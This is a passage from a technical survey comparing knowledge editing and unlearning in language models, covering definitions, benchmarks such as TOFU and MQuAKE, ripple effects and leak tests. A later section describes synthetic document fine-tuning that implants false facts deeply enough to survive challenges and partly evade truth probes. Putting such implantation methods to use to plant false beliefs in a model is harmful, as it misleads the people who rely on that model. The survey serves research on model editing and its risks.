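The argument starts from a definition of each task. Let f₀ be the original model, f the changed model, x a question and y the answer that the original model learned. Editing requires

f(x) = y* if x is in the edit set, and f(x) = f₀(x) otherwise

where y* is the new answer. Unlearning requires

f(x) ≠ y if x is in the forget set, and f(x) = f₀(x) otherwise

Li, Wang and colleagues then let ∅ stand for any sentence that admits ignorance, and set y* = ∅. An edit that makes the model answer every question in the forget set with ∅ meets the second definition, so an editing method can perform unlearning.

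The step is valid, but it does not show that unlearning must produce refusals. Editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome also satisfies f(x) ≠ y, and so does making it output gibberish. Read literally, the definitions make every edit that changes an answer a case of unlearning, which is the reverse of the claim that unlearning is a special case of editing. To single out refusals, the researchers need the further premise that an unlearned model should respond to the removed material as the original model responds to material it has never seen. They say that chat models usually admit ignorance in that situation.

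That premise is doubtful. Hossain and Kagal report results for a reference model that never trained on the forgotten TOFU authors. Its answers about those authors still scored 0.41 for word overlap with the correct ones, so it was probably writing well-formed guesses. (TOFU's fine-tuning teaches a model to answer every question, and an ordinary chat model might refuse more often.)

Hossain and Kagal also state the opposing view, that editing algorithms focus on "redirecting inputs to a new target rather than removing that information altogether". Neither definition above mentions what stays in the weights. Li, Wang and colleagues add that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining without the forget set, but the condition f(x) ≠ y does not require this. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "unlearning" means. Experiments on outputs can only show whether editors change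 answers as well as unlearning methods do.

### Editors against unlearning methods

Li, Wang and colleagues compared five editors with four unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B. In one test, the model had to forget 40 of 217 real-world facts it had learned in its original training. In the other, it had to forget 20 of 400 facts about invented sales and employment contracts, which the researchers had taught it by fine-tuning on a dataset called PISTOL. They measured word overlap, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Before unlearning, the overlap was 0.82 for the real facts and 1.00 for the contracts. After successful unlearning, it should be low for the forgotten facts and unchanged for the retained ones.

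| Method | Real facts, forgotten | Real facts, retained | Contracts, forgotten | Contracts, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Refusal training | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

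The paper lists refusal training as "DPO", but the formula it gives is for ordinary training on refusals and retained answers. That baseline is already an edit by the paper's argument.

On the real facts, AlphaEdit did best. Gradient ascent scored perfectly on forgetting, but only because the model stopped giving usable answers to anything. On the contracts, AlphaEdit forgot just as well but lost three quarters of what it should have kept, while gradient difference scored 0.80 on retained facts. When the researchers doubled the number of contract facts to forget, AlphaEdit's score on retained facts fell to 0.01, while gradient difference stayed at 0.80.

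Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editors suit the pretrained kind. Another possible explanation is that hundreds of questions about two types of contract are very similar, so their keys probably overlap, and a key-based edit spreads to any key that overlaps with its own. To save computation, the researchers also estimated the layer's existing keys from only 1,000 samples, where AlphaEdit's inventors used 100,000, and this may have weakened its protection of other facts.

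The ranking did not carry over well to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. AlphaEdit left an overlap of 0.52 on the real facts to be forgotten, and gradient difference left 0.97, which is hardly any forgetting.

The researchers reworded the questions to test whether the forgetting extended beyond the original wording. AlphaEdit's overlap on the forgotten real facts rose from 0.08 to 0.14, and gradient difference's rose from 0.30 to 0.42. They did not try to recover the facts from the weights, either by reading the activations or by further training. They also recorded the probability of the correct answer, which was 0.35 after both AlphaEdit and GRACE, even though GRACE had left most answers in place. AlphaEdit may have changed what the model writes more than what it ranks as likely. But the same measure was 0.59 for the model that gradient ascent had wrecked, so it is hard to know what it captured.

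### One refusal for many questions

ROME and MEMIT ruined the model in these tests, much as ROME does whenever it makes many edits in a row. Li, Wang and colleagues found a workaround called query merging, in which a developer joins several questions into one long query and edits that query once. This works only because the target is a refusal, so "I don't know" can answer every question, whereas in ordinary editing each question needs its own answer.

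When ROME was used to forget 80 real facts with a separate edit for each, it scored 0.00 on the forgotten facts and 0.01 on the retained ones. Merging the questions in groups of five reduced the 80 edits to 16, and ROME then scored 0.05 and 0.67. MEMIT scored 0.05 and 0.70, close to AlphaEdit's 0.11 and 0.75 on the same task. Rewording the questions did not bring back the answers ROME had removed.

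The results depend heavily on the size of the groups. Joining questions in pairs still left 40 edits, and both methods still broke the model. Joining them in tens preserved the retained facts but left an overlap of about 0.6 on the facts the model was meant to forget, perhaps because a single edit cannot cover such a long query. Still, query merging is good evidence for part of the thesis. Installing one refusal many times is easier than installing many different answers, and an editor can exploit that.

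### A prompt that passes the forgetting test

Hossain and Kagal tested editors on a harder task, matching a reference model. They edited Llama-2-7B to forget 20 of the 200 TOFU authors, or 400 questions, and tried three kinds of replacement answer. For a question about an author's popular books, the new answer was the single word "dummy", a wrong title such as "Culinary Delights: The Spice of Life", or an avoidant reply in which the model says it has no information and mentions *Pride and Prejudice* instead. They chose "dummy" because earlier work had found it worked better with ROME than "I don't know".

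They scored the results by forget quality, the p-value from the previous section. A value above 0.05 means the test detected no difference from the reference model. Only in-context editing with wrong answers (0.249) and ROME with "dummy" (0.121) passed. The best of the four unlearning baselines scored about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

In-context editing and ROME both passed the forgetting test but lowered utility, a combined score for what the model should still be able to do. The reference model scored 0.614, in-context editing 0.473 and ROME only 0.153. Gradient difference scored 0.589 but failed the forgetting test.

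The method with the best forget quality therefore changes no weights, and anyone who can leave out the editing prompt gets the old answers about the 20 authors back. With 400 questions, the approximation given earlier for this test implies that the widest gap between the two sets of truth ratios was only about 0.07, so the method did not pass merely because the test was too small. A model can come this close to the reference on TOFU's measure without having anything removed from it.

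The wrong answers may have had an unfair advantage as targets, however, because Hossain and Kagal took them from the set that TOFU supplies, and TOFU's truth ratio compares the probability of those same wrong answers with that of the right one. An edit that makes one of them more likely raises the ratio directly. With the other two targets, in-context editing failed as badly as the baselines, even though the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was similar for all three targets (0.38 to 0.47).

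These results are a problem for definitions of unlearning based on refusal, because non-answers and evasions did worse than false answers at imitating a model never trained on the authors. ROME was the exception, since with wrong or avoidant targets it damaged the model so badly that many questions got no output. Judging by the success of query merging, the reason is probably that giving 400 questions different sentences as targets requires larger changes to the weights than giving them all the same word.

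### One objective for both

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, put the kinship between editing and unlearning in more general terms. In their framework, both minimise

total loss = distance from the target on questions that should change + λ₁ × drift on questions that should not + λ₂ × size of the weight change

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer chooses. The only difference is the target. For an edit it is the corrected answer, and for unlearning it is a neutral distribution that no longer favours the old one.

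Treating unlearning as a special case of editing covers many methods, but it doesn't specify the neutral distribution to edit toward, which is the hardest part of unlearning. For a real fact, the right distribution would be the reference model's, but nobody has that model. Gradient ascent has no target distribution and only lowers the probability of an answer.

The last term rewards solutions that stay close to the original weights, which helps protect unrelated facts but may be undesirable when the aim is removal. In the distillation experiment described earlier, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights matched the oracle's outputs but still relearned Korean quickly.

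Luo, Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches by applying the editing method AlphaEdit and the unlearning method ReLearn to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. They used between 1 and 10,000 training examples on economics, physics, history and biology. Editing had more effect on the targeted questions, reaching 50 to 60 per cent accuracy in economics, while unlearning gained at most 30 per cent. Unlearning did less harm elsewhere, with scores of 63 to 82 per cent on unrelated subjects.

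Editing and unlearning also failed in different ways when the models wrote free-form answers. Editing more often changed related knowledge by accident (35 per cent, against 15 for unlearning) and more often produced contradictions (30 per cent against 12). Unlearning more often left the old knowledge in place (35 per cent, against 20 for editing).

Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 100 also changed the model's internal representations more under unlearning than under editing. A normalised measure of their similarity to the original model's representations fell from 0.86 to 0.57 under unlearning, but only from 0.85 to 0.80 under editing. With a thousand examples, editing took about six hours on one graphics processor, while unlearning took about twelve minutes.

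These figures provide little evidence about erasure, because Luo, Zhou and colleagues set up both methods to replace a fact. They trained the unlearned models to keep the rewritten fact, so a low score for unlearning partly means that it edited poorly. They also compared only one editing method, AlphaEdit, with one unlearning method, ReLearn, so the differences may not apply to editing and unlearning in general.

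### Doing both at once

A developer may want to teach a model a new treatment for Covid-19 and make it forget a false one in the same round of training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts*, studied how the two goals interfere. They say that a conflict exists when

(gradient of the editing loss) · (gradient of the unlearning loss) ≤ 0

so that neither goal gains from a step towards the other. For example, suppose the best step for the edit is (1, 0) and the best step for unlearning is (−0.6, 0.8). Their product is −0.6. Taking both steps at once moves the weights by (0.4, 0.8), which gives each goal only 0.4 of the progress that it would have made alone.

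Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that, when unlearning uses gradient ascent, learning and unlearning are certain to conflict if the facts to learn and the facts to forget are similar enough. In the extreme case where the two datasets are identical, one loss is the negative of the other, so any step that reduces one increases the other. In an experiment on TOFU, most training steps conflicted, especially when the facts to learn and to forget concerned the same authors. Without a remedy, training favoured the edits at the expense of unlearning.

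The proof assumes that unlearning lowers the probability of an answer. If unlearning instead meant training the model to refuse, the editing and unlearning losses would both raise the probability of a chosen response. The theorem would then no longer apply, although the two losses could still interfere with each other.

The LOKA method keeps several copies of one layer of the model and assigns each to a group of related facts. Where conflicts between editing and unlearning are frequent, it trains one copy on the new facts and uses NPO to train another on the facts to forget. For each question, a classifier decides whether the model uses a copy or the original layer.

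On Llama-3-8B, LOKA raised the truth ratio for the forgotten authors from 0.42 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. GRACE, with refusals as its targets, left it at 0.42, and WISE raised it only to 0.43. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that editors with external memories are poor at unlearning, and that gradient ascent is a key part of it. But the truth ratio uses reworded answers, which GRACE tends to miss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also treat a higher ratio as better, whereas TOFU's test checks for a match with a reference model, so 0.80 could be too high. Anyone with the files can also bypass LOKA's copies, as with WISE.

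### Which weights change

Most of these comparisons change both the method and the target, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) kept the facts and the training procedure the same, and compared two ways of making Gemma-7B lose the association between basketball players and their sport. The unlearning version used a loss based on log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right sport. Unlike with gradient ascent, the push on the answer fades as p approaches zero. The editing version trained the model to answer "golf".

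They repeated both, allowing different parts of the model to change. In some runs they chose the parts by causal tracing, and in others they chose them based on how the model recalls a fact. Probes trained to read an athlete's sport from the activations became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7, so the researchers inferred that the model looks up the sport in the MLPs there. Later layers extract the sport and put it in the form the question requires.

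The difference appeared on multiple-choice questions. The model still picked the right sport 85 per cent of the time after unlearning guided by causal tracing, and 87 per cent after editing guided the same way. The figures were 11 per cent for unlearning and 26 per cent for editing when only the lookup layers were changed, and 20 and 38 per cent when the whole model was trained. The choice of components changed the result by up to 74 points, while the choice between unlearning and editing changed it by at most 18.

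Unlearning did slightly better than editing in all of those comparisons, but editing did better when the team changed the lookup layers for 16 athletes from several sports. Accuracy was then 18 per cent after unlearning and 11 per cent after editing. Neither kind of target seems inherently more robust.

A likely explanation is that changes to late layers stop "basketball" from reaching the output in one format but leave the sport in the residual stream, where another format can use it, while changes to the lookup layers keep it out of the residual stream. This fits Hase, Bansal and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and suggests that a better guide exists. But even the result for the lookup layers doesn't look like ignorance, since 11 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

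In an expanded version of their study with three models, Guo, Syed and colleagues gave the edited models the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63 per cent of the lost answers after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. Editing the lookup layers had this advantage only on that task. When the edit had covered a whole sport, every edited model recovered completely, and on CounterFact none recovered more than 7 per cent.

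In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) use editing to unlearn, but they do not consider a new target enough. Their edit redirects a question to a neutral marker that ends the text, and also requires the layer's new output to be at right angles to its old one. Suppose the old value for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), which pushes the model towards "Paris", and the neutral value is (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary edit would install (0.6, 0.8), which still points partly towards "Paris". The extra requirement changes it to (0, 0.8).

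They tested a version for large batches by making Llama-3.2-3B forget 1,000 CounterFact facts. The average probability of the old answer fell from 22 per cent to 1.4 per cent with AlphaEdit and to zero with ZeroUnlearn. On reworded questions, it was still 10 per cent with AlphaEdit and 5 per cent with ZeroUnlearn. Both methods did far worse on zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, where the probability fell from 34 per cent to only 28 per cent with AlphaEdit and 25 per cent with ZeroUnlearn.

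In a two-dimensional plot of one layer's outputs, the outputs after editing with AlphaEdit and MEMIT largely overlapped with the original ones, while those after ZeroUnlearn formed a separate cluster. An edit can evidently change a model's answer without changing much of what that layer computes. Even with ZeroUnlearn, other layers may contribute to the old answer.

### The same task on a fixed list

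Unlearning and editing towards a refusal are the same task if a developer has a fixed list of questions and cares only about the output. For example, a company that keeps its weights private and wants its chatbot to stop giving out one employee's phone number can choose whichever method works best on its model.

Editing requires someone to specify the new answer, whereas unlearning aims to match a reference model, whose probabilities over possible answers nobody can write down in advance. A firm "I don't know" may differ from those probabilities as much as "Rome" does.

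They also differ in scope. Both definitions above require the changed model to answer any question outside the set as it did before. This is the locality wanted in a correction, but it would be a failure when removing hazardous knowledge. The forget set only samples the subject, so the model would still answer every dangerous question that nobody had listed.

Even for a single person, it is hard to remove a model's knowledge by editing a list of facts. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, accept that unlearning is a special case of editing. But they found that separate edits to facts about a person such as the actor Jackie Chan pull the weights in conflicting directions and leave some of the facts accessible. Their method collects facts from the Wikidata database, rewords them, and penalises edits that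 point in different directions. It needs only tens of prompts per person, but developers have no comparable list of facts from which to draw prompts for hazardous knowledge.

Finally, a correction is supposed to replace a false statement with a true one, but a refusal makes a claim about the model itself, which may be untrue. Li, Wang and colleagues noticed that AlphaEdit often produced stray words instead of the requested refusal, so they had the model write a refusal to suit each question before the edit. With 20 facts to forget, this cut AlphaEdit's overlap on reworded questions from 0.21 to 0.10, though WISE then forgot less of the original wording. Twenty volunteers rated AlphaEdit's new refusals as more trustworthy.

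The volunteers could judge only the text. One example the researchers gave the model to imitate was "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter," which is false if the edit has only suppressed the name. Another example, which says the model is unable to provide an answer, would be true either way.

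## Scope: what else should change when a fact changes

When a developer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, other facts must change too. The tower's country must become Italy, and train directions to it must lead to a station in Rome. Its height must stay the same. Other questions have no clear answer, such as where Gustave Eiffel would have had his workshops. They were just outside Paris, but if his tower stood in Rome, he might have worked in Italy or shipped the iron from France.

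The scope of an edit is the set of answers that should change with it. Locality tests check some answers outside the scope, and rewording tests check the edited fact itself, but neither covers the consequences of the edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects. They include everything else that a model would have to add, change or delete to match the new state of the world. Moving Rome to France would have many ripple effects, including changes to the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in the city, while giving the musician Prince another sibling would have few.

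### Testing the consequences

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits with questions about facts up to two steps away. It has six kinds of test, which would look like this for the tower:

| What the test covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Rome is in Italy, so the tower is in Italy |
| Facts about the new answer | The mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome |
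| Facts that lead to the subject | Gustave Eiffel's best-known building is in Rome |
| Other names for the subject | "La Tour Eiffel" is in Rome |
| Other correct answers to the same question | Adding one designer leaves the others in place |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | The tower's height is unchanged |

The evaluation included only successful edits and questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge. Even so, methods that change weights averaged between 38 and 66 per cent accuracy. With ROME on GPT-2, accuracy was 26.5 per cent on logical consequences and about 38 per cent on both kinds of two-step question. When questions used another name for the subject, accuracy was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting.

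ROME scored only 37.6 per cent on unrelated facts about the same subject, which should not have changed. This may be because its key represents the subject and varies little with the rest of the question. The edited layer then adds much the same new value whether someone asks for the tower's city or its height. An edit can therefore fail to update the facts that follow from it and also damage unrelated ones. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 failures and found that the model had kept its old answer in only 20 to 27 per cent of ROME's failures. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer or replied with something like "unknown".

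A much simpler method, which puts the new fact before the question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of two to four facts, editing one or more links and asking about the end of the chain. For example, if an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the chained questions correctly before editing. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 96.2 per cent of the new facts but answered only 7.0 per cent of the chained questions correctly. With ROME, it answered 7.4 per cent. The scoring was generous, since each question came in three wordings and the model had to get only one right.

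The gap persists in more recent tests. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high edit success but much lower accuracy on multi-step questions, with a wider gap in smaller models. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that edits related facts together. On 200 MQuAKE cases, the method scored 9.4 per cent higher than the next best one, and 15.8 per cent higher on four-step questions. But every method in that comparison received a list of the other facts in the chain that had to change, and a developer would have to draw up that list.

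### Why an edit misses a two-step question

Suppose a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and someone asks what language people speak in the city where the tower stands. If the model answers immediately, it has to retrieve the city and then the city's language in a single pass through its layers. "Rome" must therefore appear before the layers that supply facts about Rome. An edit to a late layer can make the model answer "Rome" when asked directly where the tower is, but still come too late to change its answer about the language.

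The order matters in the opposite way when the edited fact is the second step, as in "Which city contains the tallest tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built?" The question doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the model has to identify the tower first, and by then it may have passed the edited layer. ROME's new value is in the weights, but the key needed to retrieve it would then never appear at that layer.

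He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found this pattern in GPT-J. The figures are percentages, and the last column comes from a separate test on CounterFact:

| Layers edited with ROME | Two-step questions, edited fact first | Two-step questions, edited fact second | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
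| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Copying the edit into six layers gives the model more chances to use it at the right point, but it ruins most neighbouring facts. It also makes the model more likely to stop at the intermediate answer and reply "Rome" when asked for the language.

Late edits also carry over less well to reworded questions. The similarity between a subject's keys in the original question and in a reworded one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. In the two-neuron example, where C was the identity matrix and the keys had length 1, a similarity of 0.5 would mean that only half of the edit reached the reworded question.

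Fine-tuning fails differently. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on new facts, then asked them 213 questions that required combining a new fact with another fact about its answer, such as who is head of state of a person's new country. The models got about 30 per cent right, compared with 51 to 54 per cent on the same kind of question about facts they already knew.

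To find out which step had failed, Shi replaced the internal vector at the end of a phrase like "the person's country of citizenship" with the vector that the original model computes for the new country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent, so the model could still do the second step. Fine-tuning had taught it to output the new country's name but had not changed the vector that later layers use to look up facts about the country.

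Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a loss that trains this vector directly:

reading loss = ‖h(description) − h(name)‖² / ‖h(name)‖²

For the tower, h(description) would be the vector at the end of "the city of the Eiffel Tower", and h(name) would be the original model's vector for "Rome" in the sentence "This is about Rome". A second loss discourages changes to other subjects. With LEGIBLE, the models answered 62 to 71 per cent of the 213 questions, more than they answered using their own knowledge, but kept only 46 to 66 per cent of the neighbouring facts they had before the edit. With AlphaEdit, they kept 93 to 99 per cent of those facts and answered 46 to 53 per cent of the questions. But when the edited subject was a middle step that the question didn't name, they answered only 2 to 12 per cent with AlphaEdit, similar to the result for ROME in GPT-J.

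These results also make overall scores on multi-step questions harder to interpret, because a good score may hide a model's inability to use what it has learned. For Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of the 300 MQuAKE test questions ended in the edited fact, so the model only had to output the new answer. Plain fine-tuning got 81 to 89 per cent of questions like these right, although ROME does worst on them.

A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the problem with layers by writing "Rome" first and then looking up Rome's language in a fresh pass. When Zhong and colleagues prompted GPT-J to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent after ROME and from 7.0 to 11.8 per cent after MEMIT, still well below the unedited model. They had more success with MeLLo, which leaves the weights alone and keeps the edits in a searchable list. The model splits the question into parts, answers each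 one and checks the answer against the closest edit in the list. When the list held the edits for 1,868 questions about real changes, GPT-3.5 answered 85.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was only 30.9 per cent when the list held the edits for 3,000 questions about invented changes.

Most of these models are weak by today's standards, and current models routinely reason before they answer. *CRANE* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports that editing methods fail in new ways on reasoning models. It also reports that standard tests miss these failures because they don't cover the reasoning.

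### What one fact leaves undecided

An edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location doesn't contain enough information for any editing method to work out where Gustave Eiffel would have worked. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) traces this difficulty to belief revision, the part of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Under the classical theory, when new information contradicts an agent's old beliefs, the agent should give up those that explain least, but philosophers have never agreed on how to identify them.

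Bayesian theory, which Hase and colleagues treat as the best standard available, makes the answer depend on what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose one model considers it 80 per cent likely that a tower in Rome was moved there from Paris and 20 per cent likely that Eiffel built it in Rome. If it was moved, he almost certainly worked near Paris, say with a probability of 95 per cent. If he built it in Rome, the probability is 50 per cent. Then

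P(worked near Paris) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

A second model with the first two probabilities reversed would give 0.59. Both models' answers are correct given the same edit, so a benchmark that marked either one wrong would be testing the model's background beliefs rather than the editing method.

Even without such differences, it can be unclear what else an edit should change. Learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. An edit also comes without a source or a surrounding conversation, whereas a person told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and whether they meant a replica. A language model also may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. It learned from many authors who disagreed and may answer like different ones depending on the prompt, so an edit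 could change its answers to some prompts but not others.

To avoid these problems, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where people studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They also specified how strongly each new fact should count as evidence, which ordinary edits don't do. In one example, changing where a writer had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

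The edits, made by a light form of fine-tuning, always installed the requested fact. But when a second fact about the same subject should also have changed, the edited model gave the right answer only 1 per cent of the time. The model was tiny and had not learned basic logic even before editing, so a larger one might do better. Still, the failure cannot be due to the lack of a defined correct answer, because the Bayesian model supplied one.

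A developer who only wants to correct outdated facts has a good reply to the philosophical objection. When a country changes its prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the prime minister?" clearly changes too, and it can be marked without a theory of possible worlds. Zhong and colleagues built part of MQuAKE from real changes like this between 2021 and 2023. ROME and MEMIT both installed every new fact in GPT-J, but the share of chained questions it answered correctly fell from 34.3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Unclear questions therefore don't fully explain the poor results on invented facts.

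The reply works less well as a guarantee that an edit is complete, because the agreed consequences include only those somebody thought to write down. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. The reply also offers little help with edits that make a model refuse to answer. If a model is edited to refuse to name the city the tower is in, the edit doesn't determine whether the model should still name the country.

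### Supplying the missing background

A developer can decide the open questions in advance. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe each new fact in several paragraphs that give background, supporting reasons and likely implications. A description for the tower could specify whether Eiffel moved to Italy. In the next steps of this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the description, and the developer fine-tunes the target model on them.

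Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the web pages and the marker, the model mentioned the implanted fact too often in answers to unrelated questions.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. The facts ranged from believable news, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For prompting, they wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of each false fact into single-sentence facts and edited each one.

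The researchers wanted to know how far an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training, which they call belief depth. They measured it in three ways:

- **Generality.** A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.
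- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, and checked how the probes classified the implanted facts.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often installed one aspect of a fact without the rest, and the model rarely used the fact in related tasks. Prompting worked well in related tasks, but the model abandoned the fact when challenged. For most facts, SDF worked both in related tasks and under challenge. Letting a second model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering did not consistently weaken this result. The most implausible facts were an exception. A model taught the false law of gravity used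 it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

On the ordinary probes, the false facts implanted by SDF and prompting mostly looked true, and the facts they replaced looked false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the implanted facts. It missed the most plausible SDF facts, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. A probe can pick up differences unrelated to belief, such as the unusual amount of surprise expressed in synthetic documents, so identifying an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model represents it as false.

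The comparison favours SDF in one respect, because its training documents came from a description that included likely implications and so may have stated some of the consequences being tested. That cannot explain all of SDF's success, since the model given a false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But SDF succeeds partly because its documents contain much more information about the new world than a single triple does.

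*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a hybrid method that requires fewer resources and trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact stated in the system prompt. The trained model accepted facts in its prompt more readily than an untrained model did, but it abandoned them when a user pushed back, unlike models trained with ordinary SDF.

### Inferring what a model should have forgotten

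Unlearning has the same problem in reverse. A model that has forgotten where the Eiffel Tower is may still infer it from the facts that the tower is on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris. To stop this, the developer also has to remove one of those facts, but the original request doesn't specify which, so the developer again has to choose which beliefs to give up. If there are n separate routes to the answer, each made up of two facts, there are 2ⁿ ways to block them all by removing one fact from each.

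Several benchmarks now test for such leaks. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Eval-DU, which uses 48 logical rules and 700 facts about 100 invented people to check whether a model can still deduce a forgotten fact from those it kept. FaithUn also tests multi-step questions, and it checks whether the model keeps unrelated facts that have the same answer. For example, a model that forgets the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should still know that the Louvre is there.

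Qian and colleagues added more ways of reaching a fact indirectly. Some of their questions follow a chain, such as asking on which continent a French citizen held citizenship without mentioning France. Others rule out alternatives, or reason backwards from a consequence that does not hold. They score forgetting as

forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before

This is unrelated to the TOFU measure of the same name. A score of 100 per cent means that the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and a negative score means that it does better than before. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

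| Method | Direct question | Chain | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

A developer who tested NPO only with direct questions would conclude that the model had forgotten nearly three quarters of what it knew, even though it could still answer most questions that required reasoning backwards. No single type of question was hardest for every method, so adding one kind of multi-step test would not be enough.

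Some of these apparent leaks may not be real, however. One sample question is what Harry Potter is responsible for as a Seeker in Quidditch, the sport in the novels. The question includes the fact that he is a Seeker, so the model can answer from the rules of the game. Qian and colleagues also compare each model only with its earlier version, although a reference model might make the same inferences.

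The developer can respond by widening the forget set, but each addition also removes harmless knowledge. To stop the model from inferring "Paris", the developer might also have to remove the location of the Champ de Mars, the neighbouring streets and the nearest Metro stations, which a visitor to the military academy next door might need. Hazardous and harmless science overlap in the same way, as the drop in ordinary virology scores after RMU showed.

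Forgetting more can also harm abilities unrelated to the subject. In Qian and colleagues' tests, a method called PALU reached a forget quality of 93.0 per cent on MQuAKE facts in Llama-3.1-8B, but halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. Another method, RMU, kept 99.2 per cent of the reasoning score but forgot little. PALU's 93.0 per cent is hard to interpret, because the paper's breakdown by question type gives it at most 80.6 per cent on the same model. Also, a model that reasons much worse may fail multi-step questions even if it hasn't forgotten the facts in them.

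### Questions nobody has tested

A developer can test only a tiny share of what users will ask. If a model makes no errors on 300 questions drawn at random from ordinary use, its error rate in that use is probably below 1 per cent, since a model with a higher rate would answer all 300 correctly less than one time in twenty. But the test doesn't measure the error rate on other kinds of question, such as those an attacker would choose.

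The developer has to rely on how the method works for anything the test doesn't cover. GRACE gives the strongest guarantee about what stays the same, because it changes nothing outside the radius of its stored keys. For the same reason, it cannot update a consequence that lies outside the radius, so after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model's answer for the language spoken around it would still be French. In-context editing and MeLLo also leave the original model intact, but whether a consequence changes depends on how well the model reasons from the new fact. With MeLLo, it also depends on whether the search finds that fact.

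ROME guarantees the output of one layer for one key. For any other question, a developer can calculate how much the edit changes that layer's output, but can't tell from this whether the final answer will change or whether it should. AlphaEdit guarantees that the output changes very little for keys like those in its sample, which protects old facts, including any that should have changed.

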